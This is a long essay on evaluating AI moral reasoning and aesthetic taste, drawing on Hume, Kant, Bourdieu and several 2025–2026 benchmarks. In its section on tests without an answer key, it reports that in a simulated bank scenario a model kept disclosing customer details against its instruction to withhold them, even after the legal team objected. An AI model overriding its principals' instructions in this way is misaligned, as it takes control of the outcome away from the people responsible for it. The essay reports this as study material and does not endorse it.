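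But pluralists may not need to say that moral truths contradict one another. "The promise counts against selling" and "her security counts in favour" are consistent, just as a car's price can be a reason to buy it and its brakes a reason not to. A contradiction arises only if she must, all things considered, both sell and not sell. In 1930 W. D. Ross distinguished the duties that bear on a case from the duty a person has once she has weighed them. Knowing both duties does not settle which one prevails, though, and she may be unable to infer it from anything else she knows. That is enough for Queloz's conclusion about models, which requires only that inference cannot settle every moral question.

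The fourth premise depends on a distinction between two ways of asking "What should I do?" The first is about what the relevant considerations support, and an adviser can answer it. The second is about whether to act on the advice, which the woman still has to decide for herself. Queloz compares this to choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting, where a person partly discovers what is important to her. He grants that the second question would remain even if moral truths never conflicted, so the conflict of values only makes it more pressing. The second question also doesn't limit the grading of advice, because a developer can mark an answer down for ignoring the father's reasons without making the woman's decision for her.

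### Three replies

Ronald Dworkin rejected the third premise. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he argued that values support one another when people understand them properly. Suppose a colleague asks what you think of his bad book, and honesty and kindness seem to require different answers. Dworkin argued that you do not yet know they conflict, because you still have to work out what kindness is, and it may not be kind to let him publish a bad book. He likewise argued that a law against murder takes away no liberty worth having, because liberty is not the freedom to do whatever one likes.

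Redefinition is dangerous because it can remove any conflict between values, just as Delta's redefinitions removed any counterexample in Lakatos's dialogue about polyhedra. Dworkin's account of liberty is more than monster-barring if it explains other cases and sometimes leads to conclusions that its user would rather avoid. It explains why hardly anybody resents the law against murder. It is less good at explaining the case of a landowner who loses a field to a new hospital. She may agree that the law is just and still feel that she has lost some liberty, and Williams thought that a theory of liberty should allow for such a loss.

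A more modest reply is that coherence can be local. Nancy Cartwright has argued that science itself is a patchwork of models, each suited to its own area. Queloz answers that these models all describe one material world, and that ethics has no such world to describe. But a language model may not need one to fill gaps in its moral knowledge. If it knows that people should return borrowed books and turn up to weddings as promised, it can infer a good deal about what they should do with borrowed umbrellas. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei recovered common-sense moral judgements by coherence alone, which suggests that everyday morality contains a lot of usable structure, at least as models learn it from text. Their test left out ambiguous cases, though, and those are the ones pluralists have in mind.

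Ruth Chang accepts that values often lack a common unit, but denies that this makes them impossible to compare. A small kindness matters less than a grave injustice, although nobody can say how many kindnesses an injustice is worth. Where two options are close, she adds a fourth possibility to "better", "worse" and "equal", which is that they may be *on a par*. Suppose someone thinks neither of two careers is better than the other. If they were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year in one should decide the choice. It usually doesn't, so the careers were not equal.

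Parity creates a problem for numerical grading. Let A be the philosophy career, A+ the same career with the extra £500, and B the consulting career. A+ is better than A, but B is on a par with both. Numerical scores can't represent this, because B would need the same score as both A and A+, whose scores must differ. A grader who gives each answer a single number will therefore sometimes invent a ranking between two good answers about the house. She can avoid this by using broad grades, or by scoring only the reasoning, not the verdict.

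### Abolition as learning and as a change of power

Pluralists can believe in moral progress, since a society may discover that it has been ignoring something valuable. The usual example is the abolition of slavery. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and passed an act in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire.

On one reading, the British learned that the slave trade was wrong. They already believed that it was wrong to kidnap, sell and whip people, and campaigners pointed out that the trade involved all three. To resist this conclusion, defenders of the trade needed a relevant difference between Africans and themselves, and they mostly relied on factual claims, such as that enslaved people were content or could not govern themselves. These claims became harder to believe after Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his autobiography in 1789. In 1792 Parliament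 received 519 petitions against the trade, many of them from places with nothing to gain by ending it.

The historian Eric Williams gave a different explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that abolition succeeded when the sugar colonies were declining and British industry no longer needed their protected markets. Enslaved people had also made slavery more dangerous to maintain, through revolution in Saint-Domingue from 1791 and revolt in Jamaica in 1831. The moral arguments had long been available, and on this reading they succeeded because power and interests had shifted.

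Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still profitable and growing when Parliament banned the trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that suppressing the trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years. This evidence counts against explaining abolition simply by economic interest. It does not rule out a shift in power as an explanation, since a reform in 1832 gave the vote to many people with no stake in sugar.

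Both explanations can be true. If a judge stops taking bribes and then convicts a guilty man, both the end of the bribes and the evidence explain the verdict. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that power distorts the moral thinking of those who hold it, so it may take resistance to make them listen to a reason they have ignored. The best evidence that people have learned something is that the old standard depended on false beliefs and on keeping certain witnesses out of the discussion.

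This supports only a modest form of (P3), the premise that revision can improve a standard. The British improved their standard, judged by values they already held. None of this would refute a slaveholder who knew all the facts but denied that the suffering of enslaved people mattered. Street's argument about evolution applies to the values on both sides of that dispute.

### Moral philosophers as experts

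Moral philosophers do not agree on a theory, though they might be expected to know the better standards if moral standards can improve. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which about 1,800 philosophers answered, 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, which centres on duties and rights; 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; and 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Respondents could choose more than one theory.

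The philosophers agreed more about cases than about theories. About 63% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and 13% would not. Asked about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, 56% would not push him and 22% would. Because there is no consensus on theory, a developer cannot base an answer key on one. A developer could sometimes base a key on philosophers' verdicts about cases, but its value would depend on how they reach those verdicts.

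Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in 2012 with more than 300 professional philosophers, along with other academics and members of the public. Participants rated pairs of cases much like the trolley and the footbridge, and the experimenters varied which came first. People who read about pushing first were more likely to rate the two actions as equally bad. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards, such as the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

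In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told some participants to take their time and consider other versions of the scenario. The effect did not shrink. It was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on that issue or had a stable opinion about it.

These results raise a difficulty for reflective equilibrium, because if the order of two paragraphs can change both a person's considered judgements and her principles, two careful people may reach different end points for no good reason. But the experiments tested only verdicts on a few finely balanced comparisons. They did not test whether philosophers are better at noticing a missing premise or a neglected consideration, which are the skills a grader of arguments mostly needs.

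### Matching verdicts and grading reasons

Researchers have nevertheless tested AI models mainly on their verdicts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 in *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey for the AAAI-26 conference. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared these with some reference answer, often from crowd workers. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, and none investigated whether a model's verdict was based on the reasons it gave.

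A test that only compares verdicts can give full marks to a bad answer. If most crowd workers say that the woman may sell, a model earns the point by giving the same verdict, even if the reason it gives is that promises never matter. Snoswell and colleagues also object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, so there is usually no correct verdict to match. They would rather test whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them, it treats similar cases alike and its mistakes are understandable. Somebody still has to decide what is acceptable, but people can often agree that an answer is unacceptable without agreeing on the best one.

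They also object that nearly all tests give the model a neat summary in which every sentence matters morally. Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and colleagues (2025) compared models with professional philosophers and people without philosophical training. On standard short cases, the models generally did better than the untrained people, but several did worse than them when the researchers buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. A real user would probably also mention the promise among irrelevant details, such as the roof repairs and the mortgage.

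A group led by Google DeepMind made the case for a new kind of test in *Nature*. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter. A model may have read thousands of discussions of a famous dilemma and merely reproduce them, which they call the facsimile problem. They propose three kinds of check:

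- **New cases.** Researchers should write dilemmas that are unlikely to appear in training text and in which the familiar response would be wrong. One of their examples is an unusual case of artificial insemination within a family.
- **Controlled changes.** A lie to one's spouse becomes more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not if it happens on a Tuesday. A competent model should respond to the first change and ignore the second.
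- **Changes of format.** In one earlier study, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

They add that tests may have to differ between cultures. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, does not think current systems have moral competence but says future ones might, according to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site.

Another approach is to cross-examine the model. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) classifies each argument by type and puts the standard critical questions for that type to the model. If a model says that the woman may sell because her father wanted her to be secure, a critic can ask how anyone knows what he wanted, and whether selling would make her secure. A model that has only imitated the form of an argument should do badly when someone challenges the individual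 steps.

### A rubric that leaves the verdict open

The largest attempt to grade moral reasons is *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues. They recruited 53 people trained in moral philosophy to write 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful to include) to +3 (critically important to include). An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one should score 100, and an answer that does the reverse should score 0.

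A small rubric for the house might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognises that a promise to someone who has died can still matter | +3 |
| Asks what the promise was meant to achieve | +2 |
| Explains how her financial position bears on the promise | +3 |
| Advises her to hide the sale from her brother | −2 |

The weights add up to 10, ignoring the minus sign. An answer that meets the first and third criteria but also advises her to hide the sale earns 6 of the 10 points, for a score of 60. None of the criteria covers whether she should sell.

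Chiu and colleagues checked whether their real rubrics were equally neutral. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for one conclusion and another group did the same for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within what chance would produce. This is direct evidence that a grader can be fair to two careful arguments with opposite conclusions, a question that Ye's comparison of two arguments for free will had left open. The evidence is limited, because a sample of 30 could miss a moderate bias, and a rubric might be neutral between verdicts but still favour a particular style of moral thought.

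The experts also agreed well on whether an answer met a criterion, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement). This is weak evidence of whether they would have chosen the same criteria, though a second expert reviewed each rubric.

On average, the reasoning of the 2025 models in the study satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations logically. Their scores had almost no relation to how well they did in mathematics or programming.

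Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, attribute much of the shortfall to the test. They asked models to write a rubric for each case, as the philosophers had. The rubrics by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the considerations in the human ones, although the same models' ordinary answers scored 68 to 72. A model's answer can leave out a consideration that it would have listed if asked for a rubric.

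They also found that many human criteria were narrower than *MoReBench*'s own instructions allowed. Under those instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, without being tied to one line of argument. One model rewrote the criteria that were too narrow, 44% of the total, and another reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is a revision of a standard in the sense of (P2), because Zhu and Lazar found that the criteria conflicted with a principle the criteria's writers had accepted, and gave a reason for changing the criteria. Whether it improved the standard is less clear, because more general criteria are easier to meet. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Small models may reason about these dilemmas as well as large ones, or the revised rubric may no longer separate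 good answers from adequate ones. *MoReBench*'s experts had also written deliberately poor answers, and scoring those with the new criteria would help to decide between these explanations.

### Tests without an answer key

Researchers can also test whether a model's verdicts hang together, without saying which verdicts are right. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring a factory had instructions to leave a chemical leak alone until lawyers had reviewed it, but had evidence that waiting would be harmful. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario and five levels of seriousness, ran every combination 100 times, and scored four properties:

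- **Stability (S):** paraphrasing the scenario does not change how often the model acts.
- **Monotonicity (M):** as the stakes rise, the model acts more often, less often or equally often, but does not swing back and forth.
- **Decisiveness (D):** the model does not act about half the time in the same situation. If it acts with probability p, this score is 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaged over the levels of seriousness. It is 0 when p is 0.5.
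- **Pareto viability (P):** when everyone affected prefers one option and the authorities permit it, the model chooses that option.

The overall score is the fourth root of S × M × D × P, so a zero on any property gives zero overall.

No model did well in all three scenarios. At one level of seriousness, paraphrasing alone made a 99-percentage-point difference to how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted, and eight of the nine models had at least one such gap of more than 50 points. In a scenario about a bank's privacy rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the customer the details and scored 0.81, while Kimi K2.6 mostly followed its instruction to withhold them and scored 0.80. Claude lost its marks by insisting on disclosure even after the legal team had said that the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

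Three scenarios are too few to rank models, and Libert and colleagues do not try to. They also warn against using the score for training, because a model could raise it by following rigid rules. Their results resemble those of Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found that irrelevant changes also affected philosophers' verdicts, but Libert and colleagues had no human comparison group.

Models seem more consistent when they only have to identify what matters morally. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), eight models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. Irrelevant changes often altered how many features they listed but had little effect on the content. If both findings hold up, models are more reliable at identifying considerations than at weighing them, and weighing is where pluralists expect the fewest inferences to be available. The two studies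 used different cases and tasks, so this conclusion is tentative.

Pluralism also makes it harder to say what should count as a failure. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether a model's choices fit a single ranking from less to more wrong, and treats such a ranking as necessary for one kind of moral competence. On Chang's view, a competent judge may lack a complete ranking because some options are on a par. A similar doubt applies to decisiveness, since a person may choose either of two options on a par without being confused. A model that advises thousands of people is in a different position, because it may tell two people with the same problem to do opposite things without either of them knowing.

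### What people prefer to read

Other researchers ask people which moral advice they find better. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults explanations of why various acts were or were not wrong, some by GPT-4 and some by people, without saying which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness and intelligence. When they later had to guess the source, they did better than chance. The human writers had no special training in ethics, and the researchers suggest using people who have it.

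In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues made a harder comparison, using dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

Neither study can show that the model reasoned better, because readers may reward a warm tone or a tidy structure. Ratings of thoughtfulness are some evidence of quality if readers can recognise it, but the studies did not test that ability against an independent standard. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl (2023) showed 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT that argued either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Readers' judgements moved towards the advice they had seen, yet 80% said that they would have judged the same way without it. Because ChatGPT had argued for both sides, its influence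 on readers did not indicate which side was right.

*MoReBench* and the controlled changes proposed by Haas and colleagues test reasoning more directly, because a model can give an answer that readers like and still fail. Still, neither proves that a model's stated reasons produced its verdict.

### Anthropic's constitution

A developer has to train its models on some view of ethics while all this remains unsettled. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, describing the character and values it wants the model to have. The constitution leaves the nature of ethics open and uses "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary senses, with whatever status the correct theory of ethics gives them. It allows that there may be a universal moral truth or a privileged human consensus, or that ethics may be culturally contingent, indeterminate or confused. Anthropic thinks Claude can try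 to be good without settling these questions, as people do.

The constitution recommends a method close to reflective equilibrium. Under this method, Claude should treat moral questions as rigorously and humbly as open empirical ones, spread its confidence over several theories, and adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. It should also keep a strong default toward conventional behavior, and take a conclusion that seriously conflicts with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. In the formal model of reflective equilibrium, this gives heavy weight to faithfulness to the starting commitments. That weight guards against persuasive arguments for terrible things, but in 1780 it would also have counted against some of the arguments for abolition. The constitution reduces this problem by letting Claude reach unconventional conclusions in discussion while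 restricting how it acts on them.

*Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, objects that such documents reduce many moral languages to a few portable principles, labels and scores. It calls this moral compression. Words such as "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" can conflict in a single case and mean different things to different groups, and the company makes many of the choices between them before any user asks a question. Whoever wrote the small rubric for the house likewise decided in advance how much a promise to the woman's father should count, giving it three points, the same as her finances.

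## Taste: good critics and the evidence about them

A developer who doubts that anyone can write a fair rubric could look for good judges instead. The Scottish philosopher David Hume proposed this for art and literature in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757).

Hume starts from two opinions that both pass for common sense. One is that a feeling cannot be wrong, since it refers to nothing outside itself. At most one of a thousand different opinions about a fact is right, but every one of a thousand different feelings about a poem is right, and it is pointless to ask who has found the poem's real beauty. The other is that some comparisons are ridiculous. Anyone who ranked the poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal would seem as foolish as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. Hume observes that people accept the first opinion when two works are close in merit and forget it when they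 are far apart.

Hume agrees that beauty is a feeling and not a quality of the object. But he argues that people's minds work in similar ways, so certain qualities tend to please them, and that the rules of art are generalisations about what has pleased people in many countries and periods. Critics can get these rules wrong. If readers turn out to enjoy a supposed fault, he thinks critics should stop calling it one.

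### The key in the barrel

Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

The kinsmen had what Hume calls delicacy, the ability to notice every ingredient in a mixture, even in tiny amounts. They would have had it even if nobody had emptied the barrel, but convincing the bystanders would have been harder.

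A critic can't prove a judgment by emptying a barrel, so Hume suggests another way to convince a doubter. The critic states a principle, shows the doubter a case in which he already feels its effect, and shows that it applies to the work in dispute. Suppose the ferry story opens with the narrator announcing that she is lonely, and a reader sees nothing wrong with it. A critic might remind him that explaining a joke spoils it, and then point out that the empty deck had already conveyed the loneliness. If the sentence now seems weak to him, he has learned that he missed something. If he still likes it, the critic can try another example, but she can't force him to agree.

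The key also proves less than Hume needs. It shows that the barrel contained iron and leather, but not that tasting of them makes a wine worse. Some drinkers pay extra for a Riesling that smells of petrol. The story therefore gives more support to a standard for noticing things than to one for liking them.

### Hume's judges

Hume thinks few people are qualified to judge, because a good judge needs five things:

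- **Good sense.** She can see how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose.
- **Delicacy.** She notices fine details as well as obvious ones.
- **Practice.** She has experience of the art, and she reads a work more than once, because a first reading is hurried and confused.
- **Comparison.** She knows works of different kinds and quality. Someone who has met only crude ballads will admire them too much.
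- **Freedom from prejudice.** She forgets whether the author is her friend or enemy, and puts herself in the place of the audience for which the author wrote.

Hume's most explicit statement is that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges, wherever they can be found. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, points out that Hume also hints at other standards in the essay, including rules and the test of time. The judges matter most for something as new as the ferry story, since time has not tested it and the existing rules may not fit it.

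Even ideal judges will sometimes disagree. Hume thinks a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and that people respond more readily to the manners of their own country. He calls these differences blameless, but still thinks other judgements are wrong by the same standard. A developer could use this distinction by asking judges to say separately whether an opening is weak and whether it is simply not to their taste.

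Hume is less forgiving of moral differences. If a poet presents cruelty as admirable, Hume counts that as a defect in the poem, even if the poet's contemporaries saw nothing wrong with it. He can accept that Homer's princesses fetch water, but the inhumanity of Homer's heroes makes him enjoy the poems less.

### Finding the judges

An obvious objection is that the theory is circular. If good works are those that good critics admire, and good critics are people who admire good works, we can't identify either without first identifying the other.

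Hume replies that whether someone has the five qualities is a question of fact. We can check much of this without deciding which works are good. An editor can show that she follows a complicated argument and has no connection with the author. To test her delicacy, someone could secretly change a few words in a page she knows and ask her what is different. Practice and comparison are harder to check independently, because reading a thousand poor ballads would not qualify her. She needs experience of good works, so somebody must first decide which works are good.

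Hume relies on the test of time, which doesn't require a critic to certify a work first. Homer pleased people in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased people in Paris and London, despite every change of religion, government and language.

But many later critics have disagreed with Hume about one of his own examples. He thought it as absurd to rank John Bunyan equal to the essayist Joseph Addison as to rank Ogilby equal to Milton, yet they have rated *The Pilgrim's Progress* above anything Addison wrote. A defender of (P3) can say that these critics overcame a prejudice against a tinker's plain prose, while a sceptic can say that plain prose came into fashion. To support the first explanation, the defender needs a reason that might have persuaded Hume, such as that Bunyan's plainness makes his allegory vivid.

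In *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), the philosopher Jerrold Levinson asks why someone who is happy with thrillers should care what ideal critics like, even if such critics exist, can be found, and agree with each other.

Levinson also starts with works that have lasted. Because they have rewarded people in very different times and places, they probably offer something unusually worthwhile. Good critics are people who can appreciate these works fully. If these critics also admire a new novel, their admiration is evidence that the novel would reward others who learned to read it as they do.

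This gives the thriller reader a reason to try the novel, but perhaps not a strong one. Learning to enjoy it takes time he could spend on thrillers, and the critic who promises him greater pleasures may have lost her own taste for thrillers. For a developer, this means that a critic's grade and a user's reported satisfaction can differ even when both are accurate. A critic may be right that a demanding opening to the ferry story would reward a practised reader, even though the user wanted something to read on the ferry.

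### Reasons without proof

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1790 that a person who finds a wine agreeable speaks only for herself, whereas a person who calls something beautiful demands that everyone agree, even though she cannot prove that it is beautiful. Kant says that if someone reads him a poem he dislikes and then cites famous critics and their rules in its favour, he will stop his ears, because he has to feel the pleasure himself before he can call the poem beautiful.

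Kant justifies the demand by arguing that this pleasure comes from imagination and understanding working freely together. Everyone has these faculties, since nobody could know anything without them. But different objects could bring the faculties into harmony in different people, so Kant has not shown that everyone should enjoy the same poem.

Kant's account explains why counting votes seems an odd way to settle a question of taste. He describes a young poet who keeps believing in his poem although everyone tells him it is bad. Later, when practice has sharpened his judgement, the poet changes his mind of his own accord. If he had given in earlier, he would only have been repeating other people's opinion. A judge model that predicts what critics will say is similarly repeating their opinions, though its predictions may still be accurate.

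In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the British philosopher Frank Sibley explained how critics can give reasons for a judgement that they cannot prove. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase is pale and thin with curving sides, but Sibley thought it takes taste to see that it is delicate. The vase is delicate because of its colour and shape, and might stop being delicate if either changed. But another vase with pale colours and curving sides may be insipid, so no list of such features guarantees delicacy. At most, a rule can exclude a quality. For example, a picture painted entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish.

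A critic can point to the curve, compare the vase with a heavier one or suggest a metaphor, until the other person sees the delicacy too. Ted Cohen objected in 1973 that nobody can draw a clear line between words that require taste and words that don't. Even if the line is blurred, Sibley's argument points to a risk in writing rubrics. "Uses short sentences and few adjectives" is easy to check, but a dull opening can satisfy it as well as a restrained one. "Is the prose restrained?" is closer to what the grader wants to know, but only a judge with some taste can answer it. Simple checks are safer for criteria that exclude something, such as stories set on a train.

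### Taste and social class

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that what passes for good taste is largely a sign of social class. In his surveys of 1,217 people in France in the 1960s, preferences in music and painting varied with education and social origin, and so did opinions about which subjects would make a beautiful photograph. People with more schooling were more likely to choose cabbages and to dismiss a sunset as trite. He thought that educated families pass on a way of looking at art that feels natural to their children, and that people use it, often without knowing, to recognise people like themselves and keep others at a distance.

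Hume's example of someone with no basis for comparison is "a peasant or Indian" who admires a coarse painting. If all his qualified judges are gentlemen with the same schooling, their judgments are not independent, and their agreement may reflect that schooling instead of what pleases people in general. The test of time has the same weakness if the same class chose which books to preserve and teach.

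But a preference can come from a privileged upbringing and still respond to something real. The ability to read music also varies with social class, yet a trained musician who hears a wrong note is still correct. The key would have been in the barrel even if only noblemen could taste it. To show that a preference is only a marker of class, a sociologist would need further evidence, for example that people drop it once a lower class takes it up, or that people from other backgrounds who have had the same practice are still not persuaded by the critics' reasons.

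### Familiarity

The psychologist James Cutting (2003) tested a simpler explanation of taste, the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like things because they have encountered them before. He took 66 Impressionist works from the collection of Gustave Caillebotte, a painter who bought his friends' pictures, and matched each with a work by the same artist of similar style, date and subject. To estimate how familiar each picture was, he and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries, where they found the 132 pictures 4,232 times in 980 books.

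He then showed the pairs to 166 students and asked which picture they liked better. In 59% of cases they chose the one that appeared more often in books, although they said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures. Students who had taken an art history course showed the same preference as those who had not. Children aged six to nine, who saw fewer pairs, chose the more common picture only 51% of the time. Cutting's explanation is that they had not yet seen enough Impressionist art.

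In his last experiment, he tried to undo the preference. Over 21 lectures, he showed another class the rarer picture in each pair four times and the more common one once, for about two seconds each and without comment. When 116 of these students chose between the pictures, they preferred the more common one only 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the first experiment. Because the paintings were the same, their quality cannot explain the change.

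Cutting concludes that exposure helps maintain a canon, the set of works that a culture treats as exemplary. Publishers and museums reproduce certain pictures, people come to like them, and this encourages more reproductions. If so, Homer's long reputation may owe something to schools that taught him because earlier schools had. That would make the test of time weaker evidence of quality.

The experiments are weaker evidence against the rest of Hume's theory. Cutting matched his pairs so closely that there may have been little difference in quality to detect, and Hume agreed that people treat tastes as equal when works are close in merit. Two seconds of exposure might change which of two Monets people prefer without making anyone prefer Ogilby to Milton. The children's answers also fit Hume's theory, because children lack practice.

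Nanay, in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, adds that the students were reporting a first impression. The philosopher Richard Wollheim spent about two hours with a painting before he judged it, although the critic Clement Greenberg was known for judging at first sight. Nanay mainly objects that showing people a particular Sisley several times tests only their liking for that Sisley. A sceptic about taste in general would need to show that exposure to some pictures makes people like others of the same kind.

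*Taste in Art* (Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring, 2017) provides some evidence of this sort. Participants rated some abstract pictures higher after a lecture with images of stained tissue under a microscope. A lecture on art history raised the ratings of all the art they saw, and a lecture on the history of a town, without pictures, raised none. So an anatomy class can lead people to like some abstract art more, but the art history lecture had a broader effect, and knowledge may explain part of that.

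### Bad art and second looks

In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) tested whether repeated exposure also makes people like bad paintings more. They compared works by the American artist Thomas Kinkade, whose paintings of glowing cottages sold extremely well but whom critics despise, with works by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. The Millais paintings were little known and had similar subjects and colours. According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw some of the paintings more often than others over seven weeks of classes, then rated all 60 images on a ten-point scale.

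The more often the students had seen a Kinkade painting, the less they liked it. Their ratings of Millais's paintings did not change significantly, although a co-author says in the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* that the ratings rose. Either way, familiarity alone cannot explain taste.

Hume had predicted something like this when he wrote that florid and superficial beauty pleases at first but soon palls. The result also gives Levinson's thriller reader a practical reason to listen to critics, because their low opinion of Kinkade predicted how ordinary viewers would feel after seeing his paintings a few more times.

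The result comes from only one pair of artists, and boredom rather than quality could explain it. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a theory that people first grow to like a new image and then tire of it, sooner if it is simple. Perhaps Kinkade's pictures are simpler than Millais's, or more like one another. A follower of Hume might answer that tiring people quickly is one way for a picture to be bad, but some simple pictures, such as good road signs, are no worse for being boring.

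In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) go further and propose repeated viewing as a rough test of quality. They considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as another example of bad art, but dropped him when they found they were coming to like his paintings, reasoning that this wouldn't have happened with bad art. That was a reasonable application of their test, but a poor way to prepare an experiment on whether the test works. If researchers remove every "bad" artist whom people come to like, they are excluding counterexamples, as Delta did with polyhedra, and their theory can't fail.

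What viewers do while they look also seems to matter. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, people with little experience of art came to like difficult portraits more when they had to evaluate them repeatedly, but not when they only became familiar with them. This supports Hume's view of practice, which involves examining a work from different angles. Cutting's students, by contrast, saw each picture for two seconds and had no reason to think about it.

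### Wine judges

Hume's main example of delicacy was a pair of wine tasters. Robert Hodgson, a retired professor who owned a small winery, tested modern ones from 2005 to 2008, studying 65 to 70 expert judges a year at the California State Fair's wine competition. Panels of four received 30 wines at a time. The organisers had poured three of the glasses from the same bottle without telling the judges.

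Only about one judge in ten kept all three glasses within a single medal category. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. In 2009, Hodgson compared 13 American competitions and found that a gold medal in one was almost no help in predicting a gold in another. Of the wines entered in more than three competitions, 47% won at least one gold, and 84% of those gold winners won nothing in at least one other competition.

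Experience and a good reputation, then, are not enough to make a Humean judge. But Hodgson's method helps Hume answer the charge of circularity. It identifies unreliable critics without assuming which wines are good, because a judge who gives the same wine a bronze and a gold must have been wrong at least once. A good judge must pass this test, but a consistent judge may still have bad taste.

Hume wanted a joint verdict, and averaging can cancel random errors. If a judge's score for the same wine typically varies by four points, and different judges' errors are independent, the average of four judges varies by about two points (4/√4) and the average of sixteen by about one. The competitions used panels and still disagreed, which suggests that four judges were too few or that the panels differed in taste. Tasting 30 wines in a row also makes it hard to keep the calm and attention that Hume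 thought a judge needs. Models don't get tired, but a developer can still test a judge model's consistency by hiding the same answer three times in a batch.

### TasteBench

Two benchmarks from 2026 apply these ideas to AI. One tests models that judge designs, and the other tests models that make them. For *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built TasteBench from 250 pairs of items, such as posters, logos, book covers and software designs. Three human experts judged which item in each pair was better made, more coherent and better suited to its brief. Under the rubric, they had to ignore popularity, and they saw no figures for clicks or shares. The majority's choice became the correct answer.

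The researchers then looked for ways to score well without any taste, and found two:

| How to choose | Share of pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50.0% |
| Pick the item whose file name contains a telltale word | 91.2% |
| Always pick the first item | 95.6% |
| Five AI models, with the order randomised | 94.8% to 97.2% |

Always choosing the first item scored so well because whoever assembled the pairs had usually put the better one first. Wu and colleagues randomised the order before testing the models, so the models could not have benefited from this pattern. But the original order may have influenced the experts if they saw the pairs that way.

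A third problem is that the pairs were too easy. The experts were unanimous on 247 of the 250 pairs and split two to one on the other three. All five models matched the experts on every pair of brand, book and technology designs. The models differed only on the visual pairs, such as posters and photographs, where they scored from 84% to 91%. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the other categories as unmeasured rather than solved.

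The difference in quality within these pairs is more like that between Ogilby and Milton than that between two Monets. The models' success supports Hume's claim that some differences in quality are plain, but it doesn't show whether models can make finer judgements. The benchmark tries to exclude disputed pairs by dropping any on which fewer than 60% of experts agree. But when three experts each choose one of two items, at least two always agree, so the rule never excludes a pair. Harder pairs would split the experts more often, and a larger panel could then show which pairs have a clear answer and which are a matter of blameless preference.

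### DesignTaste

*DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared images from six generators with award-winning work by professional designers. The winners were 100 posters from a competition for Germany, Austria and Switzerland and 303 works of various kinds from an international competition. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reconstructed a brief for each work without describing the winner's solution. Each generator produced one image per brief, and the same language model scored the generated images and the winners without being told which were which.

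The experts here were the award juries, who had chosen the winners over other entries but never saw the generated images. No designer rated either group for the benchmark.

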